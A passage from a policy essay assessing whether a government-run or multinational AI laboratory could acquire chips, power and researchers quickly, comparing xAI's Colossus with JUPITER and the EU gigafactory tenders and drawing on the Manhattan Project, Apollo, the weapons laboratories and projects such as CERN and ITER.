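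xAI built its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, much faster. Builders first quoted 18 to 24 months, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, so xAI took over an empty appliance factory instead of building a data centre. Lockwood cites Nvidia's figures of 122 days for the construction and 19 days from the arrival of the first rack of chips to the start of training. Elon Musk switched the cluster on in July 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Tom's Hardware. gentic.news, a weaker source, dates the purchase of the factory to early 2024, which would put about six months between site and first use.

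The EU is now trying to build at xAI's scale. It wants up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres that companies would build and run and public bodies would buy time on. The Commission announced the plan in February 2025, and an informal call drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says the Commission had expected four or five. The Commission once hoped to choose the winners by the end of 2025, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

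EU law had to change before EuroHPC JU could invite bids for AI gigafactories. Ministers agreed their position on the amendment on 9 December 2025, and the Council of the EU (2025) warned that the long negotiations would leave governments less time to find their share of the money. EuroHPC JU planned to invite bids in February 2026 or later, and did so on 30 July. The original deadline was 12 November, but a week before that date EuroHPC JU moved it to 4 February 2027 for medium-sized sites so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for large sites moved to 3 December and then to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

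The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and they will then have up to 18 months to open their gigafactories. If they sign contracts in March and take the full 18 months, the first gigafactories will open in September 2028. In November 2026, Virkkunen told reporters only that she hoped the projects could start within a year, which could mean an opening as late as spring 2029.

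| Step | JUPITER | EU gigafactories | Colossus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Choice of host, June 2022 | Announcement, February 2025 | Purchase of factory, early 2024 |
| Call for bids | January 2023 | July 2026 | No public tender |
| Contract | October 2023 | During 2027, on current plans | Date not public |
| First use | May 2025 | About September 2028 | July 2024 |
| Chips at first use | About 24,000 | At least 25,000 or 40,000 per site | 100,000 |
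| Time from start to first use | 35 months | About 43 months | About 6 months |

The table is somewhat unfair to the public projects. The 122 days exclude the time xAI spent securing its chips, and both xAI and Nvidia benefit from appearing fast. But JUPITER was not unusually slow for a European machine. EuroHPC had picked France to host its next computer of this class, Alice Recoque, by October 2023, but signed the contract only in November 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed for Alice Recoque, Europe's New Exascale Supercomputer* (2025). The machine is due in 2027.

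Delays of this length matter because the largest training runs keep growing. Belfield thinks they could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4 and 2030, or about 3.7 times a year. At that rate, a cluster just big enough for the largest run when planning began would be too small by a factor of about two after six months and about 46 after 35 months. A joint laboratory that bought at JUPITER's pace would have to order a cluster big enough for the largest run expected three years later, and its members would have to pay for a cluster that seemed far too large when they approved it.

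### What slows a public buyer

Public bodies usually have to buy through open tenders, whereas a private company can negotiate directly with a supplier such as Nvidia. In an open tender, the buyer publishes its requirements and the method for scoring bids, any qualified supplier can compete, and the buyer must choose by the published method. These rules make favouritism harder and help officials defend the price to parliament. For the gigafactories, EuroHPC will evaluate the bids with independent experts, and its governing board will then rank them, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026).

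JUPITER's delay came mainly after the tender, however. The tender took under nine of the 35 months, while the stage from contract to first use took 19. Jülich needed a building as well as a computer, and it signed the contract for a modular data centre only in January 2024, more than three months after the contract for the machine (Helmholtz's *Next Milestone for JUPITER* (2024)). The federal research ministry paid for the data centre, while the computer had three funders. xAI moved into an existing building, and one company made all the decisions. A joint laboratory would therefore gain more from a ready site with a power supply than from an exemption from tenders.

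JUPITER also has to serve scientists in many fields. Jülich tested the bids with software used in physics, climate science, chemistry and biology, and only two of the 12 scientific applications used in the purchase were AI programs. Over 130 groups then applied for early access. A laboratory with a single purpose could write shorter requirements, compare bids faster and give the whole machine to its own staff from the first day.

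Governments also want the purchase to help their own industries. JUPITER's contract includes a smaller section with Rhea processors designed in Europe, and Schöne reported at the inauguration that these would not arrive until 2026 or 2027. He calls this section an experiment that delays have already made outdated, and expects it to provide about 5 petaflops, around half a percent of the Nvidia section's performance. Because Jülich could run the two sections separately, the late processors didn't hold up the rest. A joint laboratory whose members insisted on local suppliers could copy that arrangement and keep any part made by only one member's company out of the training cluster.

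The gigafactory rules have similar aims. An EU-controlled company must coordinate each project, and bidders need a plan to have European-controlled software running within four years of opening. A public board must approve major changes in ownership. These conditions protect users from interference by foreign governments, a reasonable concern after the American export order shut off two of Anthropic's models. But each condition adds to what bidders must negotiate before they can sign.

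Splitting the computing power across sites may be a bigger drawback than any of these conditions. EuroHPC wants four medium gigafactories and three large ones, and Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) reports that they will be in at least seven member states. A bid can cover several countries, but with only one site in each, and EuroHPC will then spend EU money at every site.

The rules measure a gigafactory's size in units equal to one H100. A medium gigafactory must open with 25,000 and grow to 75,000, and a large one must grow from 40,000 to 100,000. All seven together would have at least 220,000 at first and 600,000 when complete. According to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), Colossus alone had roughly 200,000 H100s and similar chips by September 2025, plus about 30,000 of a newer type. The rules therefore don't require any single gigafactory to match what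 xAI had in one place a year earlier. Belfield's training run for 2030 would need tens of millions of H100s. Even if all seven gigafactories could work together as one machine, the required 600,000 would be at most 6% of that.

A joint laboratory could rent time on these sites instead of building its own, but it could not be sure of getting a whole cluster. Operators will also be serving commercial customers, so they have to promise only their "best efforts" to free enough chips for one very large training run. The EU will pay for access worth up to 17% of what each site spends on computing equipment, and national governments must at least match that. Private investors cover the rest of the cost, which EuroHPC estimates at €4–5 billion or more per site.

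These investors have begun to hesitate. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which summarises another outlet's interviews with participants, reports doubts that enough companies want to rent chips to train their own models. It adds that only €1 billion of the EU's promised €5 billion is available now. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments have yet to agree. A joint laboratory would be a customer of the gigafactories, so a firm commitment from it to rent chips might help them as much as they helped the laboratory.

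### Memory and power

A buyer with cash and a signed contract may still have to wait for parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Reuters reported in October 2025 that SK Hynix had already sold everything it would make in 2026. Cloud companies that order years ahead get their chips first, and a laboratory that was holding a tender while they ordered would get its chips after them.

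Getting electricity takes even longer. The Memphis factory came with 15 megawatts, far too little for 100,000 H100s, and the 150-megawatt connection to the public grid came into service only in 2025. Until then, xAI ran gas turbines on the site, according to gentic.news. The local chamber of commerce sped up approvals, according to Converge Digest.

Lockwood notes that air pollution in the area had exceeded the national limit for three years in a row before 2024. So xAI gained some of its speed in a way that harmed its neighbours. A laboratory founded by several democracies for the public good would find this hard to copy, although its host government could legally allow it.

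The power needed is growing fast. JUPITER runs within a limit of 17 megawatts, and a large gigafactory must eventually support 150 megawatts. The International Center for Future Generations assumes 470 megawatts for its European laboratory, and Belfield expects the largest training run of 2030 to need 5,000. Even companies take years to build power lines and generators on that scale, and governments have more control over this than any company does.

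### What states can do that companies cannot

Supporters of a joint laboratory can fairly respond to the record of JUPITER and the gigafactories by pointing out that European governments bought those machines as ordinary customers. A group of states that took the project seriously could change the market.

MacAskill sets out several ways to do this in the Forethought note. Governments could promise to buy a very large number of chips at a future date, which would make it less risky for Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to expand. They could commission power stations, waive environmental and zoning rules, or order utilities to send electricity to the project. They could also move the project to the front of the queue for chips. The United States can already do this under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of private ones, as it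 did in wartime.

Members could also use their position in the chip supply chain. Four of the nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan are included because the chip industry depends on them. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. South Korea makes most of the memory, and Japan and Germany supply materials, equipment and optics. MacAskill suggests the members could guarantee chips for the project, persuade ASML and TSMC to expand, and deny supplies to countries that break the rules.

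Belfield explains that this could work because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59. His own plan would make access to advanced chips the main reward for joining, and a company can't offer its partners anything similar. Only countries that regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard could import the chips, and the members of his allied partnership would train frontier models together.

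The same supplies also give smaller members some power over the United States. MacAskill notes that the Netherlands or South Korea could threaten to withhold machines or chips, or to sell them to China, if the United States went ahead alone. He admits that such threats seem far-fetched today but thinks they would become more credible if leaders believed AGI was close.

This plan has gaps. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, though Taiwan could join later. The project would therefore depend on a manufacturer whose home country had no founder's vote. Withholding machines works slowly, because chip factories already own the ones they need for current production. New factories take years to build, so in the short term a priority order only gives the laboratory chips that would have gone to somebody else. This would speed up the laboratory and slow down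 its private competitors, but some of the companies left waiting for chips would be from member states.

The tools also belong to governments rather than to the laboratory, and the United States has the strongest ones. A European laboratory would have fewer. After a trade deal with Washington, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the gigafactories access to hardware, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. All three are American companies, and their exports need the American government's consent. Europe could use ASML as leverage, but that would risk its own laboratory's chip supply.

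A ban on private frontier training would make procurement much easier. The companies would have huge clusters that they could no longer use for their biggest runs, and the laboratory could rent or buy these instead of building its own. MacAskill's plan includes such a ban, but it also spreads the project's data centres across the founding countries and gives every founder's leaders access to kill switches for them. The project might take over the companies' existing clusters for the half of its data centres that would be in the United States, but it would probably have to build much of the rest.

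### Trading researchers for chips

A laboratory that succeeded in getting chips but struggled to hire might hope to make up for missing staff with computing power. More chips allow researchers to run more experiments at once and to test ideas at a larger scale, so each of them learns more in a month. Economists describe such trade-offs with a formula called a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weight on the two inputs, it is

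output = (½ × *C*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where *C* is compute and *L* is the number of researchers, both measured as multiples of a starting level. The Greek letter ρ (rho) describes how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. At ρ = 0 the formula turns into the square root of *C* × *L*. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input holds back the other, like a kitchen with plenty of ovens and too few cooks.

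Suppose the laboratory has half the researchers it wanted and twice the compute. If ρ = 0.5, its output is (½ × √2 + ½ × √½)² = 1.125, which is 12.5% more research than with a full staff and the original compute. If ρ = 0, output does not change. If ρ = −1, it falls by 20%. The elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), expresses the same property as ρ.

| ρ | Elasticity | Output with half the staff and twice the compute | Compute needed to make up for losing half the staff | Compute needed to make up for losing three-quarters |
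|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.125 | 1.67 times | 2.25 times |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The bottom row is the worrying one for a treaty body. If compute and researchers complement each other that strongly, a laboratory with half the staff could not quite match a fully staffed one even if it bought every chip in the world.

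Equal weights are an assumption, and changing them changes the result considerably. Economists often base the weights on how much an organisation spends on each input. In the budget that the International Center for Future Generations proposes, staff account for a seventh of the cost. If researchers have a weight of one-seventh and everything else counts as compute, the laboratory could replace half of them with 10% more compute at ρ = 0.5 and 20% more at ρ = −1. Extra chips, sites and links on that scale would cost about €2.5–5 billion over three years, while halving the staff would save €2.25 billion. The laboratory would therefore not save money this way, but it could afford the extra compute if it couldn't hire enough researchers. This result depends on the budget being sensible, which nobody has tested.

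Few researchers have tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which makes compute a good substitute for researchers. The estimate fell to roughly zero, meaning that neither input can replace the other, when they accounted for useful experiments having to grow along with the best models, so that a given amount of compute supports fewer of them each year.

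In the example with equal weights, half the staff and twice the compute, the higher estimate gives an output of about 1.15 and the lower one gives 0.5. The study covers only four companies over a decade, which is too little data to show which estimate is right. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 between capital and labour in American manufacturing, which would put ρ between −1 and about −0.4. But factory machines can't write code, so their result may be a poor guide to AI research.

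The formula also treats all researchers as alike. A laboratory with half the usual number of engineers, including those who had already trained a frontier model, would do far better than one that lacked exactly those people. Extra chips can make up for a shortage of people to run experiments, but a team that doesn't know why its training run keeps failing will mostly use them for larger runs that also fail.

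### AI systems as research staff

Computing power may become a better substitute for researchers as AI systems take over some of their work, because the laboratory could then use its chips to run more of these systems as well as more experiments.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, and no outside body has checked the figure. It also had good reason to look advanced, because it published the estimate two months before selling shares to the public.

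Even taken at face value, a 26% share would let a laboratory with the same tools match its original output with about a quarter fewer people, not half. This assumes that the index measures shares of working time and that the tasks Claude leads need no human time, which is generous, since people supervise them. Researchers would still have to do the other 74%, so the same staff could do at most 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as much. The speed of the rise matters more, since the share grew from almost nothing in six months.

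OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own measurements, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The system may save a good deal of time, but if it needs help that often, it still needs experienced supervisors, the staff a treaty organisation would find hardest to hire.

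An independent test had less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens, though they fit the companies' own accounts, in which AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth doing.

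This suggests that AI could replace many of the engineers a joint laboratory fails to recruit before it could replace the few people who decide what research to do. But the best systems belong to the companies the laboratory would be competing with, and those companies ban customers from using them to build rival models. A European laboratory would have to negotiate an exception or settle for weaker open models. MacAskill's project would not have this problem, because its contractors would use their own systems.

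OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, about six months before the first gigafactories would open on the current schedule. Companies often miss such targets, and OpenAI paused much of its work on its most capable models in September because of safety incidents. But if OpenAI came close to its target, private labs would be running automated researchers before European governments had finished installing the chips.

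## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the weapons laboratories

Supporters of a joint laboratory can answer many of the doubts about hiring, money and chips by pointing to the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The American government built an atomic bomb in under three years and landed men on the Moon in eight. Both were crash programmes, in which a government concentrates people and money on a single goal to reach it as soon as possible. Martin and Halina note in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that calls for a similar AI programme have become common.

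The Manhattan Project and Apollo are better evidence of what a government needs to move fast than of whether it can beat private competitors, because no private company was trying to build a bomb or reach the Moon.

### Why the Manhattan Project was fast

The Army put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the bomb project on 17 September 1942. Within two days he had approved the purchase of the Oak Ridge site and obtained the right to use the highest priority rating for materials. Factories used these ratings to decide whose orders to fill first. The head of the War Production Board hesitated to grant the rating until Groves threatened to go to the president. But the top rating was too high for everyday orders, and the project did not get a suitable one until July 1944.

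Few people could overrule Groves. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted a committee of seven or nine to supervise him. Groves asked for three because he could keep that many well informed, and he got his way. Under MacAskill's plan, six governments would have to agree to a major decision.

Groves also paid for several methods at once, since nobody knew which would work. Oak Ridge enriched uranium by three different processes, while reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium. In the summer of 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos found that their planned design would not work with the plutonium from the reactors. Because a smaller group had already been studying another design, implosion, they could switch to it without starting again, and they tested it successfully a year later.

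Companies and universities did most of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California operated Los Alamos. According to Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973), the need for a weapons laboratory had become clear by October 1942. The Army surveyed sites in November, and Groves chose a boys' school in New Mexico, partly because the government already owned most of the land. Scientists began to arrive in March 1943, about five months after the need became clear.

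The first atomic bomb test came 34 months after Groves took over the Manhattan Project, about as long as the JUPITER supercomputer took to go from the choice of its host to its first use.

### People and money

Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to trace the project's workforce, which grew from almost nothing to a peak of 125,310 in 22 months. The project had hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them had joined by August 1945.

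Most of the Manhattan Project's roughly 125,000 workers built or ran factories. Los Alamos employed a couple of thousand people at most, similar to the 1,000 to 3,000 staff in current plans for a joint AI laboratory. The closest equivalent today to the other 123,000 would be the people who make chips and build data centres.

The Manhattan Project kept its factories going by constantly replacing workers. About 20% of Hanford's construction workers left in an average month, and three resigned for each one the managers dismissed. Of those who resigned, 26% cited illness, 13% poor working conditions and only 2% wages. A laboratory that relies on tacit knowledge could not replace its researchers at that rate.

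The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a report for Congress. The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Monthly figures that the historian Stan Norris posted below Wellerstein's article add up to $1.3 billion by the end of 1944, almost nine times the estimate. If the European laboratory that the International Center for Future Generations proposes overran by the same factor, its cost would rise from €31.5 billion to about €277 billion.

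Congress did not know what it was paying for, so it did not object to the overrun. In February 1944 its leaders gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check", and Stimson discouraged members who asked questions. Parliaments in several democracies would probably not fund a joint laboratory on those terms, and if they did, the laboratory could hardly claim to be accountable.

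### How the scientists came, and what they earned

Oppenheimer travelled the country to recruit. According to the Nuclear Museum, he brought in whole groups, including the experimental teams of Emilio Segrè and Joseph Kennedy from Berkeley and Felix Bloch's group from Stanford. This fits Groysberg's later finding that analysts who move with their teammates keep more of their performance than those who move alone.

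Some people refused Oppenheimer. The physicist Isidor Rabi stayed at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which was developing radar, and agreed only to advise. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, in Chicago, did not move to Los Alamos until 1944. But Los Alamos competed for physicists mainly with other war laboratories funded by the same government, so the country still had the benefit of Rabi's work.

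The scientists also had conditions. An anniversary article, *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, describes a meeting in January 1943 at which Oppenheimer admitted that the laboratory would be military and its scientists would become army officers. The physicist Robert Bacher said he and his colleagues were "horrified". They argued that military control would cause friction and damage morale. Groves agreed to keep the laboratory civilian at first, and the planned change to military status never happened. Even with its great wartime powers over citizens, the government had to adapt the laboratory to suit a few dozen people it could not replace.

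Pay mattered less, although it did cause trouble in recruiting. Scientists generally kept their existing salaries, and the project could not pay them extra for living somewhere so remote. Slashdot's *Top AI Salaries Dwarf Those of the Manhattan Project*, quoting Ars Technica, puts Oppenheimer's pay at about $10,000 in 1943, or $191,000 in today's money. That is almost exactly the top of the UK AI Security Institute's range. In 2025, Meta offered one AI researcher, Matt Deitke, $250 million over four years, about 330 times as much per year.

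The law also helped the Manhattan Project staff its laboratories. The Manhattan District's own personnel history covers the wartime national controls on manpower. The government could draft young men into the army or defer their service if their work was essential, and the young scientists at Los Alamos needed such deferments. A researcher who turned down a joint laboratory today would face no comparable pressure.

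### Apollo

In 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, the United States decided to go to the Moon. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Stine dates the programme from 1960 to 1973 and puts its cost at $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Apollo accounted for 2.2% of federal spending in its peak year, 1966, compared with 1% for the Manhattan Project in its peak year, but both reached about 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP).

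Outside contractors built most of NASA's equipment, and 80% to 90% of its budget went to contracts. Its own staff reached about 36,000 in the mid-1960s, while companies and universities employed roughly 377,000 people on its programmes. NASA was therefore an expert customer with one main goal, and the companies that employed most of the country's rocket engineers worked for it.

Apollo is a better precedent for MacAskill's design than for a laboratory that hires its own researchers, because his design would also have a public body set the goal and pay companies to reach it. But NASA had thousands of engineers who could check what the contractors delivered, and MacAskill's project would need such engineers too.

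The wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) used the same method on a wider range of problems. Gross and Sampat (2022) note that people who want to copy the American war effort usually cite the Manhattan Project, though OSRD started the work on fission along with dozens of other programmes. It contracted with universities and firms, so most researchers could stay with their employers. For a joint laboratory with several promising approaches to safe AI, OSRD may be a more useful model than the Manhattan Project.

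### The weapons laboratories since the war

A contractor continued to run Los Alamos after the war. According to Berkeley Lab, which has the same arrangement, employees follow the University of California's personnel policies, or government-approved modifications of them, and the contract lists which staff costs the government will cover. The university can therefore hire outside civil service rules, but it can't pay much more without the government's agreement.

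The arrangement proved hard to leave. Robert Gordon Sproul, the university's president during the war, intended its secret weapons research to end with the fighting, but the work became more or less permanent (Pelfrey, 2018). The university ran Los Alamos without having to compete for the contract until 2005, when the Energy Department opened it to bids after a series of management, safety and security problems. Much of the laboratory had shut for seven months the year before, after a laser accident and a mistaken report that two disks of classified data were missing (Los Angeles Times, 2005). The winning group included the University of California. A joint laboratory that hired a contractor might find it similarly hard to replace once it employed everyone who knew how to do the work.

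These laboratories now compete for AI specialists with the companies that pay the most. Little is public about how many they hire or lose. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that the American government was already struggling to recruit top researchers when Meta began its hiring campaign. Leone's *Raises for some at Los Alamos* describes a modest pay rise for many full-time staff, part of efforts to retain them. The laboratory's director thanked the government agency that oversees it for granting the increase, whereas a private lab could match a rival's offer without outside approval.

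The laboratories can offer unusual work. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the think tank IFP, lists their strengths as unique datasets, world-class instruments and talented staff. These attract physicists and chemists who use AI, but probably do less to attract people who want to train the largest language models.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the Energy Department's attempt to use these laboratories for AI, and officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025. It aims to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and data, and to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The department has set 26 challenges for the mission, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026).

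MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the Genesis Mission received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in its first year. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* lists the largest recent awards, which average about $13 million each. The projects include a digital model of a fusion device and tools for designing enzymes, but none is an attempt to build a frontier model.

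The mission depends on companies for those models. Industry partners have committed $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Together with Oracle and Nvidia, the Energy Department is also building two new public machines, Equinox and Solstice, according to its slides (2026). Oak Ridge, now a leading national laboratory, is gaining speed from a private lab's system. Its researchers connected Google's AlphaEvolve, which writes and improves computer code, to their Frontier supercomputer. One of them said that work that could take months or even years had shrunk to days, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*.

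The mission is also short of money. Darío Gil, who directs it, told FedScoop that it is "limited by funding". About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. But both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and in November a Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil has also denied reports that his office is diverting other research money to the mission.

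The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, which would be roughly $125 billion a year at today's GDP of about $31 trillion. Even if the agencies spent their whole $5 billion in one year, that would be 4% as much. The mission is weak evidence that the government could not build a frontier model, since it has not tried. But it does show that the government, which has the best public laboratories in the world and says it fears losing to China, currently prefers working with private labs to competing with them.

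### The conditions, checked against a joint laboratory

| Condition | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| War or rivalry | World war and fear of a German bomb | Soviet lead in space | Rivalry with China for an allied laboratory, none for a worldwide one |
| One government in command | Yes, with Britain and Canada as junior partners | Yes | No, though MacAskill's plan comes close on ordinary decisions |
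| No private competitor paying more for the same skills | Yes | Yes, since the main employers were contractors | Only if states ban private frontier work |
| Fixed engineering target | A bomb that explodes | A landing and safe return by 1970 | Hard to define |
| Near-unlimited funds | Yes | Yes, until the mid-1960s | Affordable, but politically unlikely at present |

An allied laboratory could appeal to rivalry with China, though the private labs already do this to raise money and resist regulation. A worldwide laboratory would have to rely on fear of AI itself. Stine argues that Sputnik, the first satellite, made the public feel threatened in a way that gradual dangers such as climate change do not. The United States opened NASA within a year of Sputnik, and a serious AI accident could change opinion just as fast. But no one can predict when such an accident would happen, and by then the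 private labs would be further ahead.

The funding condition is easier to meet than it looks, because $125 billion a year is about five times the updated estimate for a competitive European laboratory. Rich countries could pay for one if they funded it as they funded the bomb or the Moon landings. But private investors spent nothing comparable in 1944 or 1966, whereas the four largest builders of data centres now expect to invest an average of more than $180 billion each this year. A budget that once made a government the only large spender in a field would now make it one of several, and it would need most of the money just to keep up.

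A fixed target helped engineers on both projects tell whether their work brought them closer, and it meant the effort could stop once it succeeded. Stine found that spending rose and then fell rapidly in both cases. More than 10,000 people left the Manhattan Project as the war ended, and Wellerstein describes Groves's organisation decaying while Congress argued about its future. A laboratory that had to match private labs would have to sustain its peak effort for years, because each new model soon falls behind. MAGIC has a more definite first aim, a model that matches GPT-4 and is provably safe, but success would be harder to recognise than an explosion because there is no agreed standard for proof of safety.

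Stine adds that the government was itself the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, so neither had to succeed in a market. American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis did have to produce something companies would buy, while also protecting the environment and reducing dependence on any one fuel. It cost $118 billion over 35 years, about as much as the other two programmes together, and people generally consider it less successful. One of its best-known projects, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, began in 1980 and closed in 1986, partly because oil prices fell. A European laboratory that depended on customers would face similar risks if private labs cut their prices. A monopoly developer working only for governments would be more like the Manhattan Project.

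The precedents are least helpful to a competing laboratory on pay. Groves did not have to match share awards, and the government controlled much of the wartime economy in which scientists might have found other work. Supporters can reasonably reply that the government created much of this situation through the draft, wage controls and priority ratings. States could create a similar one by banning private frontier work. The precedents therefore support a joint laboratory much more strongly if it comes with a ban, but they also suggest that governments take such powers mainly in emergencies.

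### Sharing the bomb with Britain and Canada

A joint laboratory would find it hardest to meet the condition that one government be in command, and the Manhattan Project's foreign partners tested that condition. Britain was ahead at first. In March 1940 two physicists at Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a few kilograms of pure uranium-235 could make a bomb. Britain began the first research project to design one in 1941, and its findings helped persuade the Americans to take the idea seriously. When Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that autumn, the British were slow to respond because they saw less to gain.

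A year later the American project was far larger than the British one, and now it was Britain that wanted to merge them. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American war research, saw little reason to share everything, and some officials suspected that Britain wanted the information for its industry after the war. In December 1942 Roosevelt approved a rule that each side would receive only what it could use in the present war. In practice this cut Britain off from much of the work on bomb design and fuel production.

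Canada suffered too. British and Canadian scientists had set up a laboratory in Montreal to build a reactor, but the Americans had bought up the Canadian uranium and heavy water it needed, and Canada could not decide who used them. By the middle of 1943 the laboratory's work had almost stopped.

Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, took the matter up with Roosevelt, and they signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Under the agreement, their countries would pool their resources, would not use the bomb against each other, and would not use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent. The United States could limit Britain's commercial use of the technology after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the arrangement.

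About two dozen scientists from the British mission then went to Los Alamos, including Frisch, Peierls and Klaus Fuchs, and others joined the work at Berkeley. They were useful, but they joined an American organisation that Groves still ran, and the plutonium plants at Hanford stayed largely closed to them. The committee dealt with policy and raw materials and left daily decisions to Groves. So the closest case of shared work was fast partly because only one partner managed it. This gives some support to MacAskill's plan to let the United States carry ordinary votes, but little to a design in which states share command equally.

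The partnership ended soon after the war. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had privately agreed to continue it, but the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, barred sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. Many members of Congress who voted for the act did not know what their leaders had promised Britain, since the Quebec Agreement had been secret and Congress had never approved it.

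Britain decided in January 1947 to build a bomb alone and tested one in October 1952. This took nearly six years, about twice as long as the Americans had taken. The British project paid ordinary civil service salaries and still succeeded, but as in the United States, no private firm was bidding for its scientists. It also had William Penney and others who had worked at Los Alamos and remembered much of what they had learned. Full cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could build nuclear weapons without American help.

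Founders of a joint laboratory could avoid part of this by putting their promises in a public treaty that parliaments ratify. The protection would be incomplete, because a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in American domestic law. MacAskill's plan to divide the model weights among the founders would guard against a lockout, but members could not learn from the weights how to train the next model. After 1946, Britain benefited from having had its own people inside the project. Smaller members of a joint laboratory could protect themselves by placing their researchers on every important team, though compartmentalisation would make this harder.

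## The speed of multinational projects

The Manhattan Project is weak evidence of how fast several governments can move when they share control, because one government ran it. Intelsat, CERN, ITER and the Human Genome Project are better evidence. Governments set up the first three by treaty. The Human Genome Project, in which 20 laboratories in six countries sequenced human DNA, had no treaty. The public agencies and the charity that paid for most of it coordinated their work by agreement.

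The table shows the time from the agreement that launched each project to its first result. CERN appears twice, once for its first accelerator and once for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometre ring where physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012.

| Project | Start | First result | Time | Who decided | Main cause of speed or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Interim agreements, August 1964 | First satellite, April 1965 | 8 months | The United States with some allied votes, while an American company managed the work | The company ordered the satellite before the treaty |
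| CERN's first accelerator | Convention signed, July 1953 | First beam, August 1957 | 4 years 1 month | A council with one vote per state, and a director-general | Design began before ratification |
| CERN's LHC | Council approval, December 1994 | First beam, September 2008 | 13 years 9 months | The same | Tight budgets and difficult magnets |
| ITER | Agreement signed, November 2006 | Start of research, planned for 2034 | About 28 years | A council of seven members, unanimous on the largest questions | Members supplied the parts, and nobody had authority over the whole |
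| Human Genome Project | Launch, October 1990 | Working draft, June 2000 | 9 years 8 months | Each funder, for its own laboratories | Better machines and, from 1998, a private rival |

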